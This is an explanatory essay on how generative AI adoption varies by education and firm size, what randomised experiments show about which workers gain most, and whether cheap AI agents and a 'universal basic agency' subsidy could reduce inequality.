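The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that the share of American adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36 per cent in August 2024 to 50 per cent in November 2025. The share of workers using it in their jobs rose from 33 to 41 per cent over the same period. Use varied widely with education. A Pew Research Center poll in early 2025 found that 52 per cent of Americans with a postgraduate degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of those who had not gone beyond high school.

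People with degrees also tend to earn more, so the early users were probably richer than average. But price cannot explain the gap, because ChatGPT had a free version throughout. Office workers have more uses for a chatbot than cleaners or drivers do, and some people may not know what it could do for them. Cheaper subscriptions would not change either of those things.

Larger businesses are more likely to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The rate was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees, and it barely changed among those with fewer than 20. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the start of the year employed 32 per cent of workers. Poleg's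 *AI adoption by firm size* shows that the gap remained in August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

By December the overall figure had reached 25.0 per cent of establishments. Lichtenberg reports that another 28.2 per cent expected to use AI within six months, as did more than half of establishments with over 250 employees, but that growth had slowed among those with fewer than 10. These plans are fairly credible because adoption matched businesses' expectations in the first half of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), and by December 2026 it was 2.3 percentage points above what they had predicted six months earlier.

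The gap between large and small firms is weaker evidence of unequal access than it looks. The survey counts a business as a user if it uses AI in any function, and large businesses have more functions. If every employee had a 5 per cent chance of doing a task for which the firm used AI, about 19 per cent of firms with four employees would count as users, as would nearly every firm with 250. The actual gap is much smaller. A plumber with two assistants can afford $20 a month, so the slowdown among the smallest firms probably has more to do with time, knowledge and the nature of the work than with the price of a subscription. Money should matter most for how many agents each firm runs, which the survey does not measure.

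### Experiments on who gains most

Several experiments found that AI helps weaker workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, as their company gradually gave them an AI system that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more enquiries an hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work dipped a little. The system had learned from past conversations, so it passed much of what the best agents already did on to beginners.

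Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) randomly gave ChatGPT to half of 453 professionals who were writing press releases, short reports and similar documents. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time, and their work scored 18 per cent higher. The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran a similar trial with 758 consultants at BCG. On tasks that suited the AI, it raised the scores of below-average consultants by 43 per cent and of above-average ones by 17 per cent. But on a problem that the AI tended to get wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

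*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, describes an experiment with small businesses in Kenya that found the opposite pattern. The researchers gave some of 640 entrepreneurs an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse. One explanation the researchers considered was that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems.

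These results are compatible because the participants had different decisions to make. An employer or researcher had given the support agents, writers and most of the consultants a defined task, while the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, which advice to trust and how to carry it out. AI made up for a lack of skill at doing the task but not for a lack of judgement about which task to do. Starting a business looks much more like the Kenyan case, so the favourable experiments are weaker support for the hope that agents will turn people with little money into successful entrepreneurs.

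All four experiments used AI that advised people or drafted text for them. Sharp and colleagues argue that the levelling effect may not survive once agents manage whole workflows. An agent that does the entire job removes the difference between a good and a bad worker, but it also removes the employer's reason to pay either of them. There may already be signs of this in the employment data, since young people in exposed occupations have lost ground even though the experiments suggest that AI helps beginners most. Better models might also give struggling business owners better advice than the 2023 adviser did, but the Kenyan results don't show how much better.

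### Starting a business with little money

Agents lower the cost of making some things. One example is the website for which an agency had quoted $60,000. A person with $1,000 in savings could now attempt the same project. Sharp and colleagues expect cheap agents to let new firms run operations that used to need many staff.

Attracting customers does not become cheaper in the same way as developing a product. Suppose agents cut the cost of developing a product from $60,000 to $1,000, and a seller needs 1,000 customers, who each cost $50 to attract. A newcomer's total cost falls from $110,000 to $51,000, which many more people could raise. For an established company that already has the customers, the cost falls from $60,000 to $1,000. The newcomer still has to find $50,000 more than its rival. It also competes with many other newcomers using the same agents, who may push up the price of advertising.

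Established companies have another advantage in their data. A firm can use records of past customers to improve its agents, and better agents attract more customers, who produce more data. Sharp and colleagues think this loop could help a few "superstar" firms get further ahead of smaller rivals.

Running more agents on the same problem brings diminishing returns, though. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent with ten attempts and 87 per cent with a hundred. A thousand attempts would add only another 13 points, at ten times the cost of a hundred. A rich company therefore gains most from running many agents if it has many different problems worth solving, and a small business with one problem may do nearly as well with fewer agents.

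The more convincing argument that agents could reduce inequality concerns expert help. A family that could never pay a lawyer $300 an hour gains more from a competent $20 agent than a family that already has a lawyer. Agents could also compare prices, spot misleading offers and find unclaimed benefits. Complicated forms are a greater obstacle for people on low incomes, who would therefore gain most from having them automated. Sharp and colleagues warn that the advantage could reverse if public offices redesign their services for agents and neglect citizens who have none.

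### A basic agent for everyone

One proposal, "universal basic agency", would entitle every citizen to a certain amount of help from AI. A government could subsidise private subscriptions or provide its own agent. Sharp and colleagues suggest legally requiring such an agent to act only in its user's interest. A $20 monthly subscription for each of America's 130 million households would cost about $31 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of the $600 billion share-buying programme in the previous section. Choosing a single supplier would be risky because it would reduce competition and the state might find it hard to switch later.

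The subsidy would also pay for some subscriptions that people would have bought anyway, and Pew's figures suggest that many others would go unused unless people were taught how to use them. It would help tenants most when they need to understand a lease or challenge an eviction notice, and less when they are bidding for a flat that others could find first by paying for a faster agent.
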